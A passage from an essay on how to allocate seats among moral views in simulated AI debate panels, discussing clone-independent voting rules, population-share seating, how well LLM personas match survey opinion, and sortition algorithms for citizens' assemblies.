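Start with *k* views and one seat each, so that every view has a share of 1/*k*. Now replace one view with *m* versions of it, each with its own seat. The other *k* − 1 views keep their seats, the panel grows to *k* − 1 + *m*, and the divided view's share becomes

*m* / (*k* − 1 + *m*).

For a panel that began with four views, the shares are as follows.

| Versions of utilitarianism | Seats on the panel | Utilitarian share | Share of each other view |
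|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 7 | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 13 | 76.9% | 7.7% |

With three versions of utilitarianism, utilitarians who agree can block any majority, and with four they win every vote. Act utilitarians judge each act by its own results, rule utilitarians judge it by the rules that would work best if people generally accepted them, and preference utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. These differences are real, so a designer could add all three in good faith, hoping to be thorough.

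Published lists already mix levels in this way. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* has separate entries for utilitarianism and rule consequentialism, which it describes as a combination of utilitarianism and deontological ethics. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of whether language models' moral judgments are consistent, treats deontology as a whole family of theories but utilitarianism as one subset of consequentialism. A consequentialist could fairly ask why that list includes only one branch of consequentialism.

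Stakeholder groups are even easier to divide than theories. Two of the triage panel's seven seats were for patients, one from a marginalized group and one speaking for future patients. If the designer replaced the first with four patients who differ in age, language or illness, patients would hold five of ten seats.

### When two theories are one

Under a different seat rule, a view can lose out when it is divided into variants. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and 10% sure of ethical egoism, on which each person ought to do whatever is best for herself. She finds ten variants of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each has 9%. The rule philosophers call My Favorite Theory gives a single seat to the most likely theory. Egoism therefore gets the seat by 10% to 9%, and she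 may have to do something she is 90% sure is wrong.

With equal seats, by contrast, the same person's allocation depends on how many variants of utilitarianism she lists. Utilitarianism gets one seat of two if she lists it once, and ten of eleven, or 91%, if she lists all ten variants. The 91% is close to her credence only because she happened to distinguish ten variants. With three, it would have been 75%.

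Both rules therefore need a way to tell when two theories are really one. In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as one exactly when you are sure they will never disagree about a choice you have to make. This criterion ignores labels and gives a definite answer, but it is extremely strict.

MacAskill and Ord object to it with the case of Tracy, who can provide either a larger total benefit that people share unequally or a slightly smaller one that they share equally. She is almost certain of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but she is unsure how much extra weight. She gives 1% credence to each of 98 versions and the remaining 2% to utilitarianism. All 98 versions favor the equal distribution here. But because they would disagree in a few rare cases, Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion counts them as 98 theories.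 Utilitarianism then becomes Tracy's favorite theory, and she must choose the unequal distribution, which she is almost certain is wrong. With equal seats, the same criterion would give prioritarianism too much influence, because it would get 98 seats and utilitarianism only one.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. One is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right. That rule can lead a person in circles, as an example of MacAskill and Ord's own illustrates. Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories. She swaps option A for B, B for C, and C for A′, each time because two of the three theories favor the swap, and ends up with an option that all three rank below A. The other idea is that the 98 versions belong together. But then there must be a non-arbitrary way to group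 theories, and My Favorite Theory can use it. (Gustafsson has since abandoned My Favorite Theory anyway. It can commit someone to a plan that has worse expected results, by the standards of every theory she finds credible, than another plan open to her.)

His reply may save the rule from the objection, but it doesn't give a designer a way to group views. A sense that 98 prioritarianisms belong together doesn't settle whether act and rule utilitarianism do. She can get further by relaxing "never". She could test both personas, separately and more than once, on cases like the ones the panel will discuss, and give them a single seat if they always agree. Act and rule utilitarians might agree about every waiting-time policy and disagree only about whether a nurse may break a good rule on a bad night, so they count as two views if the panel will discuss such nights.

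### Clones among candidates and among voters

Voting theorists have precisely described a closely related problem. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, introduces it with an election from his childhood. At twelve, he was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte had not run and her supporters had all preferred Michelle to him, he would have lost 23 to 13.

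Tideman defines *clones* as a group of two or more candidates, but not all the candidates, where no voter ranks a candidate outside the group between two members or tied with any member. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone never changes whether a member of the group wins or, when an outsider wins, which outsider it is.

Plurality voting, in which everyone names one candidate, fails because clones divide their supporters. The Borda count, which gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot, fails because clones can help a candidate win. Suppose three agents prefer policy A to policy B and two prefer B to A, so that A wins by 3 points to 2. If B*, a slightly worse copy that everyone ranks just below B, is added, A has 6 points and B wins with 7, although no agent has changed its mind about A and B.

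The alternative vote passes the test. It eliminates the last-placed candidate, transfers those ballots to the next choice on each, and repeats until someone has a majority, so an eliminated clone's votes go to its fellow clones. But it can eliminate a candidate who would beat every rival head to head. Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, avoids that fault. It compares candidates two at a time and builds a ranking from the most decisive results down, skipping any that contradict those already included. It is independent of clones in all but a few cases. In *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, Zavist and Tideman (1989) removed those exceptions with a special tie-breaking rule.

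These rules can protect a panel from near-duplicate policies. Two of Zohny's four options differed only in the extra points for essential workers, and on another panel their supporters could easily have split their votes. The rules don't protect against near-duplicate agents, because agents are the voters. If every ballot counts equally, extra ballots for one side can change the result under any sensible rule. Tideman lists a property called homogeneity, which a rule has if repeating the entire set of ballots leaves the winners unchanged. Under such a rule, doubling the number of agents for every view doesn't change the winners as long as the copies vote alike, but doubling them for only one view can.

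### Do delegates who vote as individuals avoid the problem?

Newberry and Ord think their own proposal, the moral parliament, escapes the difficulty. Each theory sends delegates to the parliament in proportion to its credence. Utilitarianism might send 90 delegates as one theory, or nine for each of ten varieties that agree about the choice at hand. Delegates vote as "individuals", so either way utilitarianism gets 90 votes and egoism gets 10.

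The reply is right about the totals if the varieties agree about the choice and dividing the theory also divides its credence, so that no delegates are added. Equal seats violate the second condition because each new variety adds a whole seat, so the reply cannot defend that rule.

Even where both conditions hold, dividing a theory can affect a simulated debate, because delegates speak as well as vote. A designer who doesn't want to run a hundred agents might have one agent speak for each listed theory and weight the ballots by credence. The vote then stays at 90 to 10 however finely she divides utilitarianism. But the egoist gives half the speeches if utilitarianism is listed as one theory, and only one in eleven if it is listed as ten. In the round-robin debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran, GPT-4.1 often conformed to verdicts that others had already given, so nine or ten utilitarian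 speeches in a row could well move an undecided agent. The variants would also make different arguments, whereas identical delegates would repeat the same ones, so dividing utilitarianism would probably strengthen its case.

### Sharing seats by family

One remedy is to divide the seats equally among families of views, then divide each family's share among its versions. With four families, three versions of utilitarianism share a quarter of the panel, or one-twelfth each, and a fourth version would take its share from the other three. Seating all three at once requires three agents for every family, twelve in all, which makes the debate long. An arrangement that needs fewer agents gives each family one seat, and its versions take turns across repeated runs.

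*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) describes a system that uses families of moral views but does not stage a debate. A language model scores possible actions from the standpoint of five "moral clusters" (consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics), and a program combines the scores into a training signal for another AI system. The researchers chose these clusters because they involve distinct kinds of reasoning, cover a broad range of concerns and come up often in philosophy and applied ethics. Utilitarianism represents the consequentialist cluster, so a new version of it would not add a sixth cluster.

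Giving seats to families of views still leaves a dispute about how to draw the families. Someone could argue that social justice ethics, which the researchers trace to Rawls, belongs with the deontologists. *Ethics Training Agents* has a pragmatist and no consequentialist. Deontology has a fifth of the seats in one system and a third in the other, and neither share comes from an argument about how much deontology should count. If rule consequentialism really combines two families, it is unclear which one it belongs to.

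Grouping views into a family can also hide the disagreement that matters. Newberry and Ord describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has some credence in three kinds of utilitarianism. The first counts only human welfare and recommends the pie, which she would enjoy most. The second also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, and recommends the linguine. The third counts all animals and recommends the curry. If the three share one seat, whoever writes the utilitarian persona decides which meal it recommends. Tideman notices the same drawback in political parties, which keep similar candidates from splitting the vote but deny the electorate a choice between them.

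### Merging views that reach the same verdict

The designer can avoid defining theories by grouping views according to what they recommend in the case at hand. Newberry and Ord discuss one such rule, My Favorite Option, which favors the option most likely to be permissible. Kira's fourth view is a deontological ban on pork, which permits either of the other dishes. She has 30% credence in the utilitarianism that spares pigs and 20% in the ban, so her credence that the linguine is permissible is 50%, higher than for the pie or the curry. This total would be the same if either view were split into several theories.

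Merging views that recommend the same option into one seat has drawbacks. The designer has to know the verdicts before the debate, although the debate may change them. If each seat gets one vote, the opening ballot is always a tie, so someone has to give the seats different weights. The worst drawback for a board that wants arguments is that views often agree for unrelated reasons. In the first ventilator debate, Zohny's disability-rights advocate and Catholic bioethicist both backed the equity lottery, but on different grounds. A single speaker for the lottery would probably have blurred those grounds together.

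Merging only views that share both a verdict and a reason is safer. Zohny's nurse and consequentialist would have qualified for merging in the first debate but might not have in the second, where their reasons were less alike. The designer would therefore have to repeat the check for each new debate.

### Separating speeches from votes

Finally, every version of a view can speak while the versions share one vote. Suppose three utilitarians and a care ethicist support one policy, and a Kantian and a virtue ethicist support another. The first policy wins 4–2 if each participant has one vote, but the two policies tie 2–2 if each utilitarian has a third of a vote.

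With fractional votes, the utilitarians still give half the speeches. The designer can limit each family's total speaking time too, but then each utilitarian has a third as long to make its case and answer objections, which may not be enough. Fractional votes are also harder to explain to a hospital board, and they bring back the argument about weights that equal seats were meant to avoid.

Setting the weights by formula doesn't necessarily help. Dubey and colleagues consider a simple average in which all five clusters have a weight of 1, but prefer a method that reduces the influence of clusters whose scores conflict with the rest. On a panel, near-duplicate views would tend to keep their weight because they agree with one another, while a lone dissenting view would lose some. This would weaken the small views that a designer had chosen equal seats to protect.

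The hospital board counts no votes, so it should let versions with different arguments speak and drop any that repeat the others. Where votes decide the outcome, the designer should choose the families before she sees any ballots and publish the families with the result. A critic who thinks the grouping favored one side can then recalculate the tally with different families without rerunning the debate.

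## Seats in proportion to how many people hold a view

Under the *population share* rule, a view held by a fraction *p* of a population gets *p* × *n* of a panel's *n* seats. For example, a view held by 30% of a district gets three seats out of ten.

The rationale is democratic, as it is for proportional representation in elections. If everyone in the district counts equally, a view with six times as many supporters as another should have six times as many votes. The rule is the obvious choice for a health authority that wants its panel to represent the public. It also works better than equal seats when some views are near-duplicates. Dividing utilitarianism into three versions divides its supporters too, so the three together get no more seats than the one did. But the designer has to decide which population to count before she can count supporters.

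### Which population to count

Abortion shows how much the allocation of seats can depend on whose views are counted. In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed professional philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 13% considered abortion impermissible (*Survey Results*). For the general public, Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) gives figures from surveys of more than 30,000 people in 25 countries.

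| Population | Share who judge abortion wrong | Seats out of ten, before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5% | 0.5 |
| Professional philosophers | 13% | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 20% | 2.0 |
| United States | 47% | 4.7 |
| India | 67% | 6.7 |
| Indonesia | 93% | 9.3 |

PhilPapers asked about abortion in the first trimester with no special circumstances, while Pew asked about having an abortion and let people answer that it was not a moral issue. These differences could not plausibly explain a range from half a seat to nine.

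The seats given to religious traditions shift just as much with the population counted. According to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), the world's population in 2020 was 28.8% Christian, 25.6% Muslim, 24.2% religiously unaffiliated and 14.9% Hindu. Muslims and Hindus would together have about four seats on a ten-seat world panel. The United States was 64.0% Christian and 29.7% unaffiliated, so on a ten-seat American panel Muslims and Hindus would share about 0.6 of a seat with Buddhists, Jews and everyone else. Among the philosophers, 67% accepted or leaned toward atheism and 19% toward theism.

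A designer could defend counting the views of philosophers, a national population, or the people a decision affects. Philosophers have studied the theories, which helps if the designer wants informed opinion, but nobody elected them, and their views on religion are far from typical. A national population makes sense for a national law. For a single hospital's triage software, the people affected are the emergency department's patients and staff, and a national survey may not reflect their views well. The hospital could question people in the waiting room, although it would miss anyone who had given up and left. It would also have to decide whether someone who visits every month should count for more than someone who came once with a broken wrist.

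Everyone alive is the natural population to count for a question such as how to share the costs of climate change, but nobody has figures for how many people worldwide hold each view. Pew's survey of 25 countries doesn't include China, and the medians it reports across countries give Sweden the same weight as India. Counting everyone alive also excludes future people, who may have the most at stake.

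The most defensible population to survey is usually the one that will live with the decision, because the democratic rationale applies to those people. The date of the survey matters too. Pew found that the share of Kenyans who called divorce morally unacceptable fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. On a ten-seat Kenyan panel, opponents of divorce would get six seats based on the 2013 figure but three based on the 2025 figure.

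### Why survey answers don't yield shares of theories

A designer could divide seats among consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics according to how many philosophers endorse each. PhilPapers asked philosophers which of these theories they endorse, and 1,741 answered, with the option of choosing more than one.

| Answer | Endorsed it, alone or with others | Endorsed it alone |
|---|---|---|
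| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Anything else | – | 33.8% |

Deontology is ahead of consequentialism in one column and behind it in the other. More importantly, a third of the philosophers did not settle on exactly one of the three theories. The designer can leave them out, divide each of them among several theories, or write a persona for someone who accepts more than one. Each option gives a different panel, and she can't tell from the survey which is right. In *Editors' thoughts*, the survey's editors, Bourget and Chalmers, accept a common complaint that their answer options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. Care ethics, for example, was not on this list.

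If specialists resist a single label, other people are unlikely to fit one. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, propose that people making a moral judgment evaluate the person's character, the deed and its consequences together. These are the concerns of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism respectively. On this model, asking what fraction of the public is deontological makes little sense, because people draw on all three concerns. *Surveying Ethics* (2022) describes a questionnaire that measures how strongly people prefer the precepts implied in each of the three theories. This suits people with mixed views better, but a seat rule based on population share requires a count of how many people hold each view, not a measure of how strongly they prefer it.

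Asking philosophers about cases can also give a different result from asking them about principles. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into its path. A consequentialist who counts only lives saved would switch and push. In the PhilPapers survey, 63% of philosophers would switch, 22% would push and 31% endorsed consequentialism. A designer could therefore give consequentialism 6.3, 2.2 or 3.1 seats out of ten, depending on which answer she counted as consequentialist. The figure of 6.3 is surely too high, since many deontologists permit switching, and 2.2 may be too low, because some consequentialists think a rule against pushing people off bridges has better results overall.

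Religious affiliation is also a poor guide to a person's moral views. Pew found that 93% of Muslims in Indonesia considered abortion morally unacceptable, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Among Christians, the figure was 40% in Spain and 7% in Sweden, so a persona described only as "a Christian" could vote either way.

Some survey answers are hard to represent with a seat. When Pew asked Australians about gambling, 33% called it morally unacceptable, 25% called it morally acceptable, and 43% said it was not a moral issue. That last group, the largest, would get four seats in a debate whose premise it rejects. Leaving it out would turn the 33% who call gambling unacceptable into a majority.

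### Seating a view directly

A designer can turn survey results into a panel in two ways. She can measure what share of people hold a view and instruct the same share of agents to argue for it. Or she can create agents that resemble members of the population in traits such as age and education, and hope that the agents' mix of views matches the population's.

Direct seating works best if the survey measures whole outlooks rather than theories. The health authority could take the discourses from a Q study, describe each in a few plain sentences, and ask a representative sample of residents which comes closest to their own view. If the answers divided 50%, 30% and 20%, the three discourses would get five, three and two agents on a ten-seat panel. If the survey recorded only support for the software, the designer would have to invent the reasons, and two people may oppose it for entirely different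 ones.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) shows how to prepare such personas. Its researchers grouped opinions on a topic into clusters and generated a written perspective for each. A model then read each description and predicted which five considerations from a fixed list its holder would rank highest. This partly checks whether the description conveys the intended view. Each group had five agents, one for each of the five viewpoints, so the viewpoints had equal seats. To seat views in proportion to how many people hold them, a designer could keep the same personas and add copies of those from the larger clusters.

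The weakness of this method is that extra copies of a persona add votes but few new arguments. Real people who share an outlook differ in how firmly they hold it and what would change their minds. Sampling individuals is meant to recover that variety.

### Sampling citizens: Plurals

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind, first released in 2024. The system, a software library also called Plurals, draws its personas from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of American voters. It picks a real respondent, turns that person's demographic details and political positions into a description, and puts the description in the agent's system message. It samples using the survey's weights, so respondents who represent more of the population are more likely to be picked. One line of code can create twenty of these agents, which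 can then work separately, build on one another's answers in a chain, or debate in pairs.

These personas contain political opinions as well as demographic facts such as age and sex. The model still has to infer whatever the survey left out, including most of what an American might think about hospital triage.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether simulated groups could help write text that appeals to real ones. In 88% of trials, conservatives preferred a solar company pitch written with advice from ten simulated conservatives to one a model wrote without simulated advisers. Liberals preferred similarly produced charter school descriptions in 69% of trials and homeless shelter proposals in 66%. Each experiment had 20 participants. The results suggest that the personas reflected something about their audiences. But allocating seats by population share depends on how opinions are distributed,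 and a focus group can give useful advice even if its opinions aren't distributed like the public's.

The researchers also acknowledge that the data cover only the United States and exclude non-citizens, so a panel sampled for a hospital with many migrant patients would never include them. They add that nobody has a systematic account of when personas work.

### How far personas differ from the public

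Chaemin Jang and colleagues compared personas' answers with real survey answers in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They used 640 profiles of fictional Koreans, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Most profiles included details such as an occupation, a household and a short life story. Each persona answered eight questions from two national surveys on the environment and the low birthrate, choosing between two policies each time. The researchers ran the test on six models.

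With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the share of personas choosing a given policy differed from the share of humans choosing it by an average of 31 percentage points. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points. Five of the eight questions illustrate these errors.

| Policy, and the alternative offered | Humans in favor | Personas in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible work for parents, over a higher cap on parental-leave benefits | 61% | 100% |
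| Looser income limits on home loans, over special housing provisions for young families | 53% | 98% |
| Environmental protection first, over economic growth first | 68% | 90% |
| Stronger environmental penalties, over voluntary efforts first | 54% | 43% |
| Tax benefits for families, over cash support | 56% | 11% |

For a panel designer, the top row is the most worrying. A ten-seat panel that matched the Korean public would have about six agents for flexible work and four against. A panel drawn from these personas would have all ten in favor, so it would have nothing to debate.

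The personas also failed to reproduce differences between groups. The researchers made 110 comparisons in which one human group favored a policy more than another did, for instance older people more than younger ones. The personas did about as well as chance, showing the same direction in 49, the opposite direction in 51 and no difference in the other ten. Even where the human groups differed by more than five points, a gap less likely to be noise, the personas reversed the direction more often (19 times) than they matched it (14).

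Personas within a group were also too similar. On three of the original environmental questions, which have eight or nine options, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time. Two matching GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time. So sampling restores much less variety than one would expect from the number of different life stories.

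Adding detail beyond four demographic facts didn't help. The average gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with only those four facts and 31 with the full profile. The problem wasn't limited to Korea, since 256 American personas were off by 33 points on five questions. On abortion, 97% of them took the same side, compared with 61% of real Americans.

Most of these policy questions had little moral content, and a forced choice between two reasonable policies may exaggerate a model's slight preferences. However, the gap was about as large with the original questionnaires. Jang and colleagues also built agents from the records of 498 real participants in a Korean poll about nuclear reactors, including their party affiliation. This time the models usually identified which of two groups was more supportive when the groups clearly differed, but they were still wrong about the level of support.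 Before the agents received any information, the share in favor of resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, while the real figure was 57%.

This is good evidence against relying on demographic personas to produce population shares. A designer who wants six agents for a policy and four against should measure how people split on the policy and assign the agents' positions to match. She can still use sampled profiles to vary how the six supporters argue.

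### Popularity, truth and legitimacy

Even an accurate panel is open to the objection that the number of people who believe a moral claim has nothing to do with whether it is true. Pew Research Center found that 96% of Nigerians and 5% of Germans consider homosexuality morally unacceptable, but nobody should conclude from this that it is wrong in one country and not in the other.

One reply is that groups can judge better than individuals. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician, proved a version of this claim, now called the jury theorem. Suppose voters choose independently between two answers, one of which is correct, and each has the same probability, above one-half, of choosing correctly. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority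 of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Moral opinion is a poor fit for Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters judge independently and are each right more often than not. People learn their morals from parents, clergy and neighbors, so a million similar answers may reflect a few sources. And when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is even more likely to be wrong. If each of 101 independent voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Large majorities in Sweden and Indonesia disagree about whether abortion is morally unacceptable. If the question has one correct answer that holds in both countries, one of those majorities is wrong, and surveying more people there would give a more precise estimate of opinion without correcting the error.

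Even if its conditions held, the jury theorem would support majority rule and give little support to proportional seats. If 60% of a large population favored one side, that side would almost certainly be right, and there would be no reason to give the other side 40% of the votes.

The reply based on legitimacy is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the public being right. A health authority makes decisions for people who disagree, and they have an equal claim to a say even if some of them are mistaken. Allocating seats proportionally respects that claim. On this view, a panel's verdict indicates what the public might accept, so a hospital board chair who wants to know what is right should use another rule.

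A simulation has only part of this legitimacy, because people cannot choose or remove the agents that speak for them as voters can with a representative. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that synthetic personas cannot replace participation, and that affected people must be able to correct how a model represents them and contest the weight it gives them. The health authority would therefore need to publish the survey, the seat numbers and the personas before the debate, and give residents a way to object. It would also need to describe the vote as a forecast. A headline that "the public" approved the software 6–4 would be false, since no member of the public voted.

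### Minorities that lose every time

Allocating seats by population share can treat everyone equally in each debate and still leave some people with no influence over a long series of debates. A *permanent minority* is a group that keeps losing votes because the same majority always opposes it. On a 25-seat panel that mirrored Nigerian opinion, one agent would disagree that homosexuality is unacceptable. If the panel debated health services for gay patients every month, that agent would speak for the people with the most at stake and lose every time.

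A common remedy is to guarantee each view a minimum number of seats and distribute the rest by population. With *k* views, *n* seats and a minimum of *g* seats each, a view that a fraction *p* of the population holds gets

*g* + (*n* − *gk*) × *p*.

Here is the effect on a 14-seat panel of the world's religious groups with one guaranteed seat each. The figures are before rounding.

| Group | Share of world population | Seats by population alone | Seats with a minimum of one |
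|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Muslims | 25.6% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 24.2% | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Buddhists | 4.1% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Other religions | 2.2% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Jews | 0.2% | 0.03 | 1.0 |

A guaranteed seat raises Jews' share of the panel from 0.2% to about 7%, mostly at the expense of the three largest groups. It also brings back the problem of how to divide views. "Other religions" includes Sikhs, Jains, Daoists, Baha'is and Zoroastrians, all of whom could reasonably ask for their own seat. A designer therefore needs a reason for each guarantee, and being affected by the decision is a better reason than being small. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, have a much stronger claim to a seat in a debate about blood transfusion than in one about waiting times.

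If the authority wants the vote to match public opinion, it can guarantee the minority a seat but weight each vote by how many people hold that view. The minority can then speak and reply without distorting the tally. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest another way to strengthen a voice, by passing one agent's answer to all the others before they respond. In their example, a woman's comments on a company email about a workplace incident go to the human resources manager, the public relations representative and a new employee. None of their case studies measures whether this changes a decision.

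Neither measure helps a group that argues well but is still outvoted. Only a voting rule can do that, such as a two-thirds requirement or a veto over proposals that mainly burden the group. But a veto gives a lot of power to an agent whose supposed constituents don't know it exists. A more modest rule would treat the agent's objection as a reason to stop and consult the people concerned. That would also guard against a badly written persona. This is a particular risk here because, as Ashkinaze and colleagues warn, language models may be worse at representing groups that seldom appear in their training data. A guaranteed seat for patients who don't speak the hospital's language does little for them if the agent just repeats what other people have written about migrants. Spending an afternoon talking with a few of those patients through an interpreter would help them more than adding a second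 seat.

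## Selection by lot and the lessons of citizens' assemblies

A sampled persona is a guess about what someone thinks. Organizers of citizens' assemblies avoid guessing by inviting real people, and they choose members by lot, a method called *sortition*. The resulting *mini-public* is a small group of citizens who meet to deliberate on a public question. The organizers' main difficulty is that most people they invite don't come.

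### Recruiting a mini-public

Climate Assembly UK met in 2020, after six House of Commons committees commissioned it to advise on reaching net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Its recruitment followed the usual steps.

1. Parliament sent 30,000 letters. Four-fifths went to addresses chosen at random from the whole country, and the rest to addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply.
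2. People who were willing and free on the dates volunteered. There were 1,748 of them, or 5.8% of the letters sent, which is typical for the UK. They answered questions about their age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home and concern about climate change.
3. A computer drew 110 of the volunteers, no more than one per household, so that the panel resembled the UK population on all seven criteria. In the end 108 took part.

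The last step is a *stratified* draw, in which organizers choose people at random while meeting a quota of seats for each category. A quota for a 40-person panel might require between 19 and 21 women.

In Germany, municipalities keep the population registers, so organizers have to choose towns before they can choose people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares ways to choose the towns, using data from a German assembly on nutrition.

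The quotas are necessary because volunteers aren't typical of the population. College graduates, for example, accept invitations more often than other people (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*), so an unrestricted draw from the volunteers would give them too many seats.

### Raising the lowest chance of selection

Quotas correct the panel's make-up but give volunteers unequal chances of a seat. Suppose a four-person panel must have two graduates and two non-graduates, and the volunteers are eight graduates and two non-graduates. Under any method of drawing that meets the quotas, both non-graduates are certain of a seat, while graduates have, on average, one chance in four.

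Older selection algorithms made volunteers' chances of being selected far more unequal than the quotas required. They added members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. This usually produced a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of being on it. Flanigan and colleagues examined one such algorithm, LEGACY, which had been used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits assemblies. In nine of ten real assemblies, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected.

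The replacement, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It works out a lottery over complete panels, then draws one. There are far too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery among those. It then adds whichever panel would improve fairness most, and repeats until no other panel would help. Some small set of panels is provably enough for the fairest possible lottery.

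These are the results for four of the ten assemblies.

| Volunteers | Seats | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance with LEGACY | Lowest chance with LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In the median assembly, LEGACY gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance of selection than LEXIMIN gave anyone. Flanigan and colleagues also found that volunteers with certain combinations of features had low chances across all the assemblies. LEGACY may therefore have been excluding particular groups, along with any distinct views they held.

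### Which panels the lottery can produce

Lotteries that give every volunteer the same chance can still produce very different panels. For example, a two-person panel might need one man and one woman, and one younger and one older person. The volunteers are one younger woman, one older man, three older women and three younger men. The younger woman can serve only with the older man, which makes one valid panel. Any older woman can serve with any younger man, which makes nine more.

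LEXIMIN can give each of the eight people a 25% chance of selection using only four panels. One panel pairs the younger woman with the older man, and the other three each pair an older woman with a different younger man. But then most of the valid pairs can never occur.

To avoid this, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) spread the lottery over as many panels as possible in *Maximally Random Sortition*. Their FairMaxEntropy algorithm is designed to give each person the same chance as LEXIMIN. In the example, it would give the first pair a 25% chance and each of the other nine about 8.3%. Their simpler algorithm, MaxEntropy, makes all valid panels equally likely. Each of the ten pairs has a 10% chance, so the younger woman and the older man each have a 10% chance of serving, while everyone else has a 30% chance. MaxEntropy is less fair to individuals, but it leaves every valid panel possible.

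The difference matters for features that have no quota. De Azevedo and Gölz took data from 86 real assemblies and hid one category of quotas at a time, such as age, to see how often each algorithm met those quotas by chance. In many cases LEXIMIN had no chance of meeting them, because none of the panels in its lottery did. The maximum-entropy algorithms did better.

Organizers of citizens' assemblies usually set quotas for features such as age and region, rather than moral outlook, and hope that a suitable range of outlooks comes with them. A designer who draws simulated panels should therefore draw from all the panels that meet her quotas. With a dozen seats and two or three quotas, she probably doesn't need a sophisticated algorithm. She can draw a panel at random and redraw if it doesn't meet the quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz use this procedure to explain MaxEntropy to practitioners, although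 it would be far too slow for a real assembly with 20 or 30 quotas.

### Quotas on attitudes

Organizers can also set quotas on opinions directly. Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change, then selected members so that the mix of answers matched a national poll. One member said he had worried that only the most passionate people would turn up, and was surprised to meet people who thought climate change wasn't real.

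| Concern about climate change | UK population | Seats in exact proportion | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 57.0 | 54 |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 36.5 | 36 |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 10.2 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 5.6 | 3 |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.7 | 1 |

The organizers chose 105 members to match the population, then used the last five places to add people from groups that were very small or likely to drop out. They did this partly because one member's illness could leave a small group unrepresented for a weekend. Northern Ireland got four seats instead of a proportional three. The organizers also report that people who were "not very" or "not at all" concerned were together over-represented by about three seats. But all of that surplus went to the milder group. People who were not at all concerned got three seats, when a proportional share would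 have been five or six. Similarly, a designer who sets a single minimum for all "opponents" could easily fill it with mild opponents and leave out the firm ones.

A quota on attitudes fixes only the starting mix. According to Involve, the charity that ran the assembly's weekends, the share of members who were very concerned rose from 46% to 56% during the assembly and reached 72% a year after it ended, while national opinion stayed about the same. Such a shift is compatible with the quota, because an assembly is meant to find out what people think once they have heard the evidence. A similar shift in a simulation would be harder to interpret, because the evidence might have persuaded the agents or they might have drifted from their personas.

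Level of concern is also a poor proxy for a moral view. Two people who are both very concerned about the climate may disagree completely about whether the rich should pay more to protect it. For the triage software, the designer would learn more from a quota based on views on whether a nurse should always be able to overrule the score than from one based on general support for the software. If she has already mapped the local discourses, she could use them as the quota categories.

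### The chance that a random draw misses a view

Suppose a share *p* of a large population holds a view, and someone fills *n* seats by drawing people at random with no quotas. Each draw misses the view with probability 1 − *p*. The draws are practically independent, so the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

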